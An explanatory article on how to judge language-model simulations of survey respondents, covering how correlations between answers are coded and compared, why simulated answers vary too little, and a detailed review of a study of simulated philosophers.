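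To calculate correlations across individuals, a researcher has to give each simulated respondent an identifier and store it with every answer. This also works when the researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, but the correlations will then reflect differences between personas and not connections between answers within a persona. The fair comparison is with correlations across individual people, not across group averages.

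### Coding, gaps and unanimous answers

The researcher first has to put human and simulated answers on the same scale. Lam and colleagues reversed four of the eight immigration questions, including the one on crime, so that a higher number always meant a more favourable view. Reversing a question in only one dataset would change the sign of its correlations with all the others. The answer format can also reverse results. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, found that on some questions the format determined whether a model ranked countries in the right order or backwards.

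The order of options needs similar care, because models can favour a position in the list. Kreutner and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last. Reversing the scale on every question for half of the simulated respondents, to cancel this bias, would create correlations between all the questions, because a preference for the last option would raise one half's answers and lower the other's. Randomising the order separately for each question a respondent answers avoids this.

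Some answers will be missing because people skip questions and models refuse to answer or return text that matches no option. Some of the philosophers whom Shi and Haupt simulated had skipped questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent failed requests again with a stricter reminder. Excluding technical errors, 99.2% of their calls produced a full set of valid answers. Williams and colleagues treated invalid output as non-response.

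If the researcher drops everyone with a missing answer, the sample may shrink to a few unusually cooperative respondents. The researcher can instead calculate each correlation from the people who answered both questions, but different correlations are then based on different groups of people. In either case, it makes sense to delete a simulated answer wherever the matching person gave none. Refusals by the model are harder to handle. If it refuses to give hostile opinions, for example, the missing answers will come mostly from one end of the scale, and removing them will change the correlations among the rest.

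A correlation cannot be calculated when every simulated respondent gives the same answer, because the variance in the denominator is zero. This often happens with GPT-5.4. In the study by Lam and colleagues, all the simulated Singaporeans gave theft and terrorism the lowest possible rating for justifiability, while real Singaporeans' ratings varied, with standard deviations of about 1.1 on a ten-point scale. Dropping such questions left 21 of the 28 possible pairs of questions on immigration and only 78 of the 171 on morality.

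Leaving out pairs that include a question with no variation in its simulated answers makes the simulation look better than it is, because artificial consensus is most complete on those questions. Entering a correlation of zero would not solve the problem, since zero would mean that the answers vary independently. It is clearest to report how many questions had no variation alongside the correlations for the rest.

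Questions with almost no variation in their answers are also a problem. In the slower mode, the simulated answers about whether immigrants fill important jobs had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. This means that at most about 14 of the 60,360 answers differed from the rest, so any association between this question and another depends on those few.

### Simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways

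Each of these choices can reasonably be made in several ways, so two careful researchers can simulate the same people and get different correlations. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much the correlations differ. The data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales and a set of demographic questions. One scale has six questions on belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other measures the difference between a person's gut feelings towards African Americans and towards European Americans. Among the 85 people, the two scales had a correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

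Cummins used nine models, five at four temperatures each and four at two levels of reasoning effort each, for 28 combinations. Each combination was tested with three levels of demographic information (none, only age and gender, or an extensive profile) and three ways of asking the eight questions (all at once, one scale at a time, or one by one). This gave 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, each applied to all 85 people.

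After exclusions for refusals, nonsense and constant answers, 232 configurations produced a correlation between the scales. The correlations averaged 0.21, close to the human value, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher normally runs one configuration, and so could have found a strong positive correlation, none at all or a negative one. The estimate closest to the human value, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with extensive profiles and one question at a time. With everything else unchanged, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

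Some of this variation is chance, since the standard error is about 0.1 for 85 people. But random sampling of answers cannot explain most of it, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0 covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Nearly constant answers may have contributed to the extremes, because when almost all simulated people give the same answer, the few who differ determine the correlation.

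Configurations that did well on one measure often did no better on others. Cummins also checked whether each configuration ranked the 85 people correctly and matched the distribution of scores. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world also tended to match that scale's distribution better (the correlation between ranking accuracy and distance from the human distribution was −0.39), but they had slightly larger errors in the correlation between the two scales (0.24). Matching the distribution on one scale was not significantly related to matching it on the other.

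Cummins also repeatedly split the human sample in two and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. The errors were similar mainly because each half had only 42 or 43 people, too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so the comparison is weak support for silicon samples. The most successful configuration came closer than the human half did in 89% of the splits, but probably by luck. It used no demographic information and asked about the two scales in separate calls, so nothing connected a simulated person's scores on the two scales, and the true correlation between them should have been zero.

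Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of twelve survey questions, using 500 of the original respondents and 66 configurations. Cummins could not analyse 13 of the configurations for all the questions, in some cases because the model refused to predict anyone's race, gender or age. For the other 53, the correlation between human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 answers was 0.72. Some configurations had very few complete respondents (one had only six), but the correlation still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100.

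GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information about each person performed best in this second study. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographic profiles ranked only at the 27th percentile for the correlation between the scales. A good result on one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will work on another.

Cummins recommends choosing a configuration using one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. With the 85 people, the chosen configuration had an error of 0.003 on the half used to choose it and 0.381 on the other half. With the 500 people, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Differences between the two tasks may explain part of this contrast, but small samples make it easy to choose a configuration that fits the noise.

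## Comparing two correlation matrices

Once the human and simulated answers are coded the same way, a researcher can calculate a correlation matrix from each set and compare the two. The result depends on the type of correlation and on the statistic used to compare the matrices. Some statistics measure only pattern, meaning which pairs of questions are more closely related than others, and some measure only level, meaning how strong the correlations are overall.

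### Which correlation for which answers

Pearson's r, the coefficient from the tram and parking example, treats answers as numbers, so a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from 4 to 5. It suits rating scales with several points. On yes/no questions, the share of respondents who say yes to each question limits how high r can go. If half say yes to one question and a tenth say yes to another, r cannot exceed 0.33, even if everyone who says yes to the second also says yes to the first. Simulated answers are often more lopsided than human ones, which can lower this limit, so variance collapse on single questions can hide over-correlation.

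The polychoric correlation is an alternative for ordered options such as "agree", "neither" and "disagree". It assumes that a continuous, bell-shaped opinion lies behind each answer and that respondents choose an option according to fixed cut-off points. It then estimates the correlation ρ between the underlying opinions. For two yes/no questions that both divide people evenly, the two coefficients are related by

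r = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

A polychoric correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.33, so a study that used one for people and the other for the simulation would find a difference where none exists. Barrie and Cerina use polychoric correlations for 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, an academic survey of American adults. Polychoric correlations work badly when almost nobody chooses one of the options, which is common in simulated answers. If even one combination of answers never occurs, the estimate can end up close to −1 or +1.

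For a yes/no trait and a rating, such as whether a philosopher specialises in ethics and how far they accept a theory, Pearson's r becomes the point-biserial correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s · √[p(1 − p)]

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average ratings of people with and without the trait, s is the standard deviation of all the ratings, and p is the share of people with the trait. Shi and Haupt use r to relate 40 features of philosophers' profiles to the philosophers' positions. The same difference between the averages gives a smaller r when the trait is rare. If the averages differ by half a standard deviation, r is 0.25 when half the sample has the trait and 0.11 when 5% does.

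Unordered options, such as a choice between three parties, need Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n(c − 1))]

χ² measures how far the counts of each combination of answers differ from the counts expected if the questions were unrelated. n is the number of people, and c is the number of options on the question with fewer. V has no sign, so it would have hidden the relations that reversed between Converse's candidates and the public. It also tends to be too high in small samples. Two unrelated questions with five options each will typically give a V of about 0.2 among 100 people.

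### Two simulators with opposite faults

Suppose a town asks residents how strongly they favour spending on a library, spending on a museum, a new bypass and cheaper parking. Residents who favour the library tend to favour the museum, those who favour the bypass tend to favour cheaper parking, and the other pairs are only weakly correlated. One simulator of their answers doubles every correlation. The other produces the same correlation values as the residents' answers but assigns the two high ones to the wrong pairs.

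| Pair of proposals | People | Doubled | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and museum | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bypass and parking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Library and bypass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Museum and parking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Library and parking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Museum and bypass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These six values are the off-diagonal entries of each matrix. The diagonal holds each question's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Let hᵢ and sᵢ be the human and simulated correlations for pair i, and m the number of pairs. The usual measure of pattern is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

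ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The doubled simulator scores a perfect 1, because multiplying every entry by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves ρ unchanged. The rearranged simulator scores −0.5. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use ρ in their overall similarity score and report the level of the correlations separately, because ρ does not detect a uniform rise.

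The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the gap between matching entries:

RMSE = √[Σ(hᵢ − sᵢ)² / m]

It is 0.19 for the doubled simulator and 0.16 for the rearranged one, so by this measure the simulator with the wrong pattern is better. The squared error has three parts:

RMSE² = (h̄ − s̄)² + (σₕ − σₛ)² + 2σₕσₛ(1 − ρ)

where σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the two lists. The doubled simulator's error comes entirely from the first two parts, which concern the average correlation and the spread of the correlations. The rearranged simulator's error comes entirely from the last part, which concerns pattern. A single RMSE does not show which fault a simulator has.

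Pattern correlation and RMSE can also give opposite rankings with real models. Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from different social groups. The persona prompts had the better pattern correlation (0.158 against 0.090) but the worse RMSE (0.679 against 0.638).

The Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of squared gaps over the whole matrix. It counts each pair twice, and the diagonal adds nothing, so for k questions it equals RMSE × √[k(k − 1)]. For a fixed set of questions, it ranks simulators the same way RMSE does. But it grows with the number of questions, so distances from questionnaires of different lengths are not comparable.

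Shi and Haupt also report the RV coefficient. For two correlation matrices H and S, with the sums running over every entry including the diagonal, it is

RV = ΣHₐᵦSₐᵦ / √[ΣHₐᵦ² · ΣSₐᵦ²]

Both simulators have an RV of 0.96. Most of that score comes from the four 1s on the diagonal, which match by definition, so a simulator whose answers to different questions were uncorrelated would still score 0.95. With 100 questions and correlations of the same typical size, that simulator would score only 0.46, because the off-diagonal entries would far outnumber the diagonal ones. An RV value therefore means little without the number of questions and a baseline. A modified version, RV2, leaves out the diagonal and gives 1 for the doubled simulator and 0.64 for the rearranged one.

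It is also possible to compare the two sets of correlations while ignoring which pair each one belongs to. Shi and Haupt sort the correlations into 20 bins between −1 and +1, which gives a human histogram P and a simulated histogram Q. They compare the histograms using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log[P(i) / Q(i)]

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

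KL is infinite if any bin contains human correlations but no simulated ones, unless the researcher first adds a small amount to the empty bins. JS is always finite and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Some software returns its square root instead, which makes small differences look larger. The rearranged simulator has a JS divergence of 0 because its histogram is identical to the human one. The doubled simulator scores 1 because none of its correlations falls in the same bin as a human one.

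| Statistic | Perfect match | Doubled | Rearranged | Unrelated answers | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal correlation | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | undefined | pattern |
| RMSE | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 | both |
| Frobenius distance | 0 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 | both |
| RV | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | both, weakly here |
| RV2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | undefined | mainly pattern |
| JS divergence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | level and spread |

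A simulator that doubles every human correlation has exactly the same RMSE as one that sets them all to zero. A simulator that gave every pair the same correlation, the human average of 0.17, would have a lower RMSE than either, at 0.09, even though it would reproduce none of the differences between pairs.

Another weakness of the off-diagonal correlation is that it depends on the direction in which the researcher scores each question. Suppose the researcher reverses the library question in both datasets, so that a high number means opposition. Nobody's opinion has changed, and RMSE, RV and RV2 stay the same. But the three correlations that involve the library become negative in both the human and simulated data, and the rearranged simulator's score rises from −0.5 to +0.64. Most of the new score comes from matching signs, which a model can easily do from the meaning of the questions. Scoring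 all questions in the same direction, where they have one, makes the test harder and more informative.

### Measures of overall constraint

Political scientists want to know how strongly opinions are correlated overall, which is a property of a single matrix. The simplest measure is the mean absolute correlation, which ignores signs and so doesn't depend on the direction of scoring. It is 0.17 for both the invented town and the rearranged simulator, and 0.33 for the doubled simulator.

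The share of variance on the first principal component, introduced above for questions that all have the same correlation, can be computed for any correlation matrix. The eigenvalues are the variances along the successive components and add up to the number of questions, so the share is the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of questions. The town's eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.7, which gives a share of 37.5%. The doubled simulator's share is 50%. The share also depends on the number of questions, since it cannot fall below 25% with four questions or 1% with 100.

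This share uses only the largest eigenvalue, so it misses any structure in the others. The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. Tulane University's *The Inverted Correlation Matrix* explains it as a volume. If all the correlations are zero, the cloud of data points is a sphere and the determinant is 1. Any correlation flattens the cloud and reduces the volume. If one answer follows exactly from the others, the determinant is 0.

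The determinant tends to shrink as the number of questions grows. Peña and Rodríguez (2003), in *Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence*, therefore proposed two measures that allow comparisons between different numbers of variables, the effective variance and the effective dependence. According to *scalar summary statistics*, a documentation page for the programming language R, the effective variance of a correlation matrix R with p variables is |R|^(1/p), where |R| is the determinant. This is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. Effective dependence is its complement:

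Dₑ = 1 − |R|^(1/p)

Effective dependence is 0 when all the correlations are zero and 1 when one answer follows exactly from the others. The town's determinant is 1.5 × 1.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.81, which gives an effective dependence of 0.05. The doubled simulator's effective dependence is 0.21, about four times as high, because the measure behaves like a squared correlation when correlations are small. Peña and Rodríguez (2000) called it an average square correlation coefficient in the working-paper version. Taking the root of order p − 1 instead of p would make the measure equal r² for two questions, so the name would then be exact. The choice of root barely matters for 52 questions, but for four it changes the town's value from 0.05 to 0.07.

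For equally correlated questions, *An AUK-based index for measuring and testing the joint dependence* (2020) gives the determinant as

|R| = (1 − r)^(p−1) · [1 + (p − 1)r]

With ten questions, increasing the correlation from 0.22 to 0.36 roughly doubles effective dependence, from 0.11 to 0.23, but raises the first component's share by only about 40%, from 0.30 to 0.42. A statement such as "twice the human constraint" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is named.

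Del Giudice (2020) wrote a tutorial on a related approach, which converts the matrix into an equivalent number of independent dimensions. One version divides the square of the number of questions by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This gives 3.6 dimensions for the town and 2.8 for the doubled simulator.

None of these measures can detect the rearranged simulator's fault, because they would not change if someone relabelled the questions. Neither a higher nor a lower value on them is always better. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė apply the same principle to reliability, scoring a model by how far its value is from the human one, not by how high it is.

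### What a simulator can score by chance

A pattern correlation of 0.1 might come from a slight resemblance or from luck. The ordinary significance test for a correlation is unreliable here because it assumes independent observations, and the entries of a correlation matrix are not independent. If a model's answers to one question out of 100 are based on a misreading, all 99 correlations that involve that question may be wrong together.

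The Mantel test solves this by shuffling the question labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recalculating the correlation between the two matrices each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original one. Shi and Haupt use 1,000 shuffles.

Four questions are too few for this test. The town's four proposals can be ordered in 24 ways, but these produce only three different matrices, whose correlations with the original are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Even a perfect simulator would therefore get a p-value of one third. With many questions, very weak resemblances become significant. In Shi and Haupt's comparison of 100 questions, a correlation of 0.064 had a p-value below 0.001. A significant resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be far too weak to be useful.

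Another way to measure chance is to shuffle the answers. The researcher randomly reassigns the answers to each question separately among the respondents, which preserves the share of each answer but removes the relations between questions. Scores from many such shuffles form a permutation null, the range of scores to expect from data with the right totals and no structure. A stricter version shuffles answers only among people with the same profile. This keeps the relations that the profile produces, so it tests whether a simulation contains relations beyond those.

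Williams and colleagues shuffled each question's averages among their ten social groups 1,000 times. The shuffled matrices had a mean pattern correlation of −0.004 with the human matrix and an RMSE of 0.849. Shuffled correlations between ten averages have a standard deviation of about 0.33. Subtracting their variance from the squared error implies that the typical human correlation was about 0.78 in size, which is plausible only because these are group averages. A matrix of zeros would therefore have an RMSE of about 0.78, lower than the shuffled matrices' 0.849. Because a model can beat the permutation null on RMSE by giving weak correlations, a matrix of zeros is a useful second baseline.

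### How well one human sample matches another

The top of the scale is below 1 because human correlations contain sampling error. For a true correlation of zero, the standard error formula given earlier reduces to 1/√(n − 1), or 0.10 with 100 people. Errors of that size are as large as many real differences in correlation between pairs of political questions. Two samples from the same population will therefore produce different matrices, and no simulator can match both perfectly.

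How much this matters depends on how widely the true correlations vary from pair to pair. Let τ be their standard deviation. Two human samples of n people each will have matrices that correlate at about

τ² / [τ² + 1/(n − 1)]

If a simulator reproduced the true correlations exactly, with no sampling error of its own, its correlation with one of these samples would be the square root of that value. The table uses τ = 0.11, close to the spread that Baldassarri and Gelman found among political issues.

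| People per sample | Standard error | Correlation between two human samples | Correlation of an error-free simulator with one sample | RMSE between two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 263 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

A pattern correlation of 0.5 would be close to the human-to-human benchmark in a study of 100 people but far below it in a study of 2,000. With samples of 100, the rearranged simulator's RMSE of 0.16 would also be hard to distinguish from the 0.14 that chance produces.

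Missing answers can make the effective sample much smaller than the number of respondents. Shi and Haupt's human data cover 277 philosophers, who answered 19% of the questions on average. If they had skipped questions at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair, giving the correlation a standard error of 0.33. The real overlap is larger if some philosophers answered most of the questions. With ten people per pair and the spread assumed in the table, even an error-free simulator would have a pattern correlation of only about 0.3.

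Researchers who have only one human sample can split it into random halves and compare them. Because each half is smaller than the full sample, the correlation r between the halves is lower than it would be between two full samples. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this, and the square root of the result is the highest correlation to expect between an error-free prediction and the full sample. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses this method to judge how well models rank survey questions. On the study's ideology measure, the two human halves correlated at only 0.35, yet one fine-tuned model correlated with a half at 0.47. The model could score higher than a human half because its predictions contained no sampling error. An error-free prediction could have reached about 0.59 against a half and 0.72 against the full sample.

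Williams and colleagues' split halves had a pattern correlation of 0.999 and an RMSE of 0.006, because averages over large groups contain little sampling error. This benchmark accounts for chance in who took the survey but not for the choice of groups. Each correlation is calculated from ten points, and a different ten groups could have produced a noticeably different human matrix.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried several human benchmarks for their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives a quarter of its weight to the pattern of correlations. The real answers of 53 employees scored about 0.83 against those of the other 210, and the answers of 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample of 263. The second score is higher partly because the 100 employees were also in the full sample, so the two matrices share some sampling error. With the spread used in the table, the pattern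 correlation alone would be about 0.85 between 100 people and a sample of 263 that included them, and 0.64 if the sample did not include them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that copies the answer shares and correlations of a dataset without a language model. When fitted to all 263 employees, it scored 0.93, beating the real answers because it had copied the sampling error of the matrix used as the standard. When fitted only to the 163 employees outside the group of 100, it scored 0.82. In a separate comparison, a second sample of 100 real employees scored below the best language models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude from this that the score cannot rank models against real respondents at this sample size.

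Sampling error also makes opinions look more connected than they are. When all the true correlations are zero, the mean absolute correlation is about 0.8/√(n − 1), or 0.08 with 100 people and 0.02 with 2,000. Effective dependence is much more sensitive to sampling error. For 68 unrelated, normally distributed answers from 100 people, it would be about 0.37, and the first component would account for about 5% of the variance, compared with 1.5% in the population. With no more people than questions, effective dependence would always be 1. Comparing 100 simulated respondents with 2,000 real ones could therefore show excess constraint even if the simulation were perfect. Researchers can avoid this by drawing human subsamples of the same size as the simulated sample.

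Another way to correct for sampling error is to split the data in half. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses the covariance between two halves to estimate how much societies really differ, since the halves share the true differences but not the errors. Similarly, multiplying each correlation in one half by its counterpart in the other, then averaging over pairs of questions, estimates the mean squared correlation without inflation from sampling error. Bootstrapping, which draws people from the sample with replacement, needs more care because it includes some people more than once. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that this lowers similarity scores by different amounts for different sources, so they use the bootstrap only to estimate standard errors.

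### Why matching factors need a permutation correction

Psychologists often compare factors instead of whole matrices. A factor is an underlying trait that a group of questions is meant to measure, and a question's loading is the strength of its relation to that trait. Tucker's φ compares the human loadings aᵢ with the simulated loadings bᵢ:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √[Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²]

Unlike a correlation, φ does not subtract the averages first. Questions on one scale usually all have positive loadings, so φ will be high even if the simulator gets the order of the loadings wrong. Suppose four questions have human loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and a simulator reverses the order to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation between the two lists is −1, but φ is 0.94, which is above the common rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity.

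The φ of 0.94 is weak evidence that the simulated loadings match the human ones. When the simulated loadings are shuffled among the questions, φ averages 0.97 over all possible orders and never falls below 0.94, so the simulator's score is the lowest these loadings allow. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also extract three factors from each questionnaire and pair the human and simulated ones by how well they match, which raises φ even when the resemblance is accidental. A fair null test has to repeat the pairing after each shuffle.

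Counts of matching questions need a baseline for the same reason. Shi and Haupt count how many of the five questions with the highest loadings on a component are the same for people and models. Two random sets of five from 100 questions share 0.25 questions on average, so an average overlap of 0.5 is twice the chance level but still very low. To get a baseline for φ, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the loadings on a 17-question scale of work engagement. For 10 of 37 models, φ was within the range that shuffling produced.

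## Simulated philosophers

A large survey records how professional philosophers disagree about most questions in their field. Shi and Haupt used it to test whether language models preserve disagreement among experts. They conclude that simulated philosophers disagree too little on single questions and that their specialities determine too many of their answers. They also conclude that answers to different questions are too strongly correlated, and in the wrong pattern. The first two conclusions are fairly well supported, but the evidence on correlations is weaker, mainly because the human data are sparse.

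### How philosophers' views are related

The human answers come from the PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have run twice. The 2009 survey had 30 questions and 931 respondents. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in the respondents' views. The 2020 survey had 100 questions and 1,785 respondents, 23% of those invited. Each respondent received 40 main questions and ten of the other 60, chosen at random, and about half completed all 100. They could accept a view, lean toward it, lean against it, reject it or give a neutral answer.

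On many central questions, no view had a large majority. Among respondents, 52% favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32% favoured the opposite view. Each of the three main theories of ethics had between 31% and 37% support, counting people who endorsed more than one. Respondents agreed more about God, with 67% favouring atheism and 19% theism.

Some pairs of views were strongly correlated. Theism correlated at 0.72 with the view that design explains why the universe seems suited to life, at −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible, and at −0.52 with physicalism. Philosophers who thought they would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation also tended to think they would survive teletransportation (0.65). These correlations are much stronger than the average of 0.15 that Baldassarri and Gelman found between American political issues,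 but they are among the strongest of several thousand pairs.

Most pairs of answers were much more weakly correlated. Theism predicted the other answers best, but it accounted for only 3.5% of their variance. The best ten predictors together accounted for 11.9%. In a principal component analysis, the first component explained 12.3% of the variance and seemed to combine rationalism with realism, especially moral realism. The second explained 8.8% and was more closely related to a science-friendly outlook. A clustering analysis found some small groups of related views but no large ones.

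A philosopher's speciality usually made a moderate difference to their views. Among those who took a side, 75% of specialists in aesthetics considered aesthetic value objective, compared with 53% of other philosophers. Some differences were in an unexpected direction, with 54% of logicians favouring classical logic, compared with 73% of everyone else. The difference was much larger in philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

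### 277 profiles and seven models

Shi and Haupt collected 277 public profiles from PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, together with 5,281 answers to the 100 questions. They turned each profile into a persona prompt with the philosopher's institution and country, the place and year of their doctorate, up to five specialities and up to eight further interests. The prompt included none of the philosopher's views. The model then received a question with its list of options and chose one or more.

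Each prompt contained one question, and the temperature was 0, so correlations between simulated answers come almost entirely from differences between profiles. The sample over-represents philosophers from North America (74%, compared with 50% in the 2020 survey). This limits how well the results generalize to the whole profession, but the comparison is fair in this respect because the simulated philosophers have the same profiles as the real ones.

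| Source | Answers available | Variance per question | Strongest correlation between a trait and an answer | Variance on six components | Pattern correlation with humans (main analysis, component analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277 philosophers | 19% | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% | 0.089, 0.049 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% | 0.094, 0.055 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% | 0.156, 0.108 |
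| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% | 0.064, 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% | 0.083, 0.079 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% | 0.041, 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% | 0.041, 0.016 |

The fine-tuned Llama had extra training on answers from the 2009 survey. As a second check, Shi and Haupt compared the specialist effects, but not the correlations between questions, with those in the full 2020 survey. The two human sources are probably not independent, because survey respondents could make their answers public, and many of the 277 may have done so.

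### Less disagreement on each question

With answers coded from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the human variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25, or one step on the five-point scale. The models' standard deviations were 65 to 83% of that. Some of the lost variation is due more to models repeating one answer option than to shared philosophical views. Mistral answered "agnostic" 54% of the time, and Qwen answered "lean toward" 55% of the time.

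The temperature of 0 explains part of the loss, because it removes most of the disagreement among philosophers with the same profile. Raising the temperature may not restore much of that disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put each survey question to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

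The simulated philosophers' answers vary too little, and the variance that remains depends too much on their profiles. It equals 42% of the human variance in GPT-5.1 and 70% in Claude, and profiles account for nearly all of it. Among people, a speciality explains far less. The strongest correlation between a speciality and an answer in the 2020 survey's published tables is 0.48, which corresponds to 23% of the variance on one question. Most of the correlations in those tables are below 0.2, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance.

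The size of the loss is uncertain because many simulated answers are missing. Shi and Haupt attribute the gaps to refusals and to replies that their software could not interpret. But the software interpreted every reply from GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude, and 51 to 64% of these models' answers are still missing.

The coding of multiple-choice questions is a more likely cause. Shi and Haupt analyse one option per question, and a model could reply by accepting a single option. Suppose the analysed option is the biological view of personal identity, that a person remains the same as long as the same living organism survives. A reply that accepts only the rival psychological view may then count as missing, although it implies rejecting the biological one. The 2020 survey's own analysis counted accepting one view as rejecting the others. If Shi and Haupt did not do the same, their coding could hide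 differences between simulated philosophers.

Two results suggest that the measured variance depends on which answer option is used. Shi and Haupt list cosmological fine-tuning, the question of why the universe seems suited to life, among ten questions on which Claude's answers had no variance. They also report that Claude's answers about the design explanation correlated at 0.81 with specialising in philosophy of religion. A correlation requires those answers to vary, so the variance calculation must have used a different option.

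The paper describes choosing the option with the greatest variance, but Shi and Haupt's project page describes choosing the one with the most responses. The project page gives a human variance of 0.071 and model variances of 0.020 to 0.040, so philosophers vary 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as the models. In the paper, they vary 1.4 to 2.4 times as much. Every model varies less than the human sample in both versions, so that finding is more secure than the size of the difference.

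Other studies have found both larger and smaller losses of variation. In the Singapore simulation by Lam and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated answers averaged only 23 to 24% of the human figure, and it was lower on every question. The loss was smallest for homosexuality, the moral issue on which the model represented Singaporeans as most divided. Ku included respondents' real answers to other questions in the prompts and found variance ratios of 0.84 to 0.85 for language models. The ratio for a conventional statistical model was lower, at 0.72, so variance collapse is not peculiar to language models.

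Simulated experts can also match real ones well in aggregate. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with human respondents. Simulated and human views differed by an average of 8.4% for the physicists and 8.9% for the philosophers, although the physicists' prompts contained little beyond their discipline and career stage. This is evidence that false consensus on single questions is not inevitable, but it does not show whether each simulated person combines views as real people do.

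### When a speciality determines the answer

A specialist effect is a difference between the views of specialists in a field and those of other philosophers. Shi and Haupt classify the specialist effects in their simulations as accurate, amplified or spurious. The full 2020 survey is a better standard for this classification than the 277 profiles, because fewer than five specialists in the profile sample had answered some of the relevant questions.

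| Speciality and view | 2020 survey | 277 profiles | Simulated philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion and theism | 78% against 17%; correlation 0.40 | – | Correlation 0.88 in GPT-5.1 |
| Ancient philosophy and Aristotelian practical reason | Correlation 0.26 | 1.9 points higher | 68.9 points higher on average, significant in all seven models |
| Philosophy of biology and the biological view of personal identity | Not among the correlations listed | 11.4 points higher, not significant | About 43 points higher across four models; correlation 0.93 in GPT-5.1 |

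Shi and Haupt treat theism as the accurate case because human specialists in philosophy of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to be theists. GPT-5.1 gets the direction right, but its correlation is more than twice the human one. The survey's percentages imply that about 8% of respondents were specialists. If the same were true of the simulated philosophers and every answer were yes or no, a correlation of 0.88 would require at most about 2% of non-specialists to be theists, compared with 17% in the human data. A simulation can therefore describe the specialists correctly and still omit most of the theists who work on other subjects.

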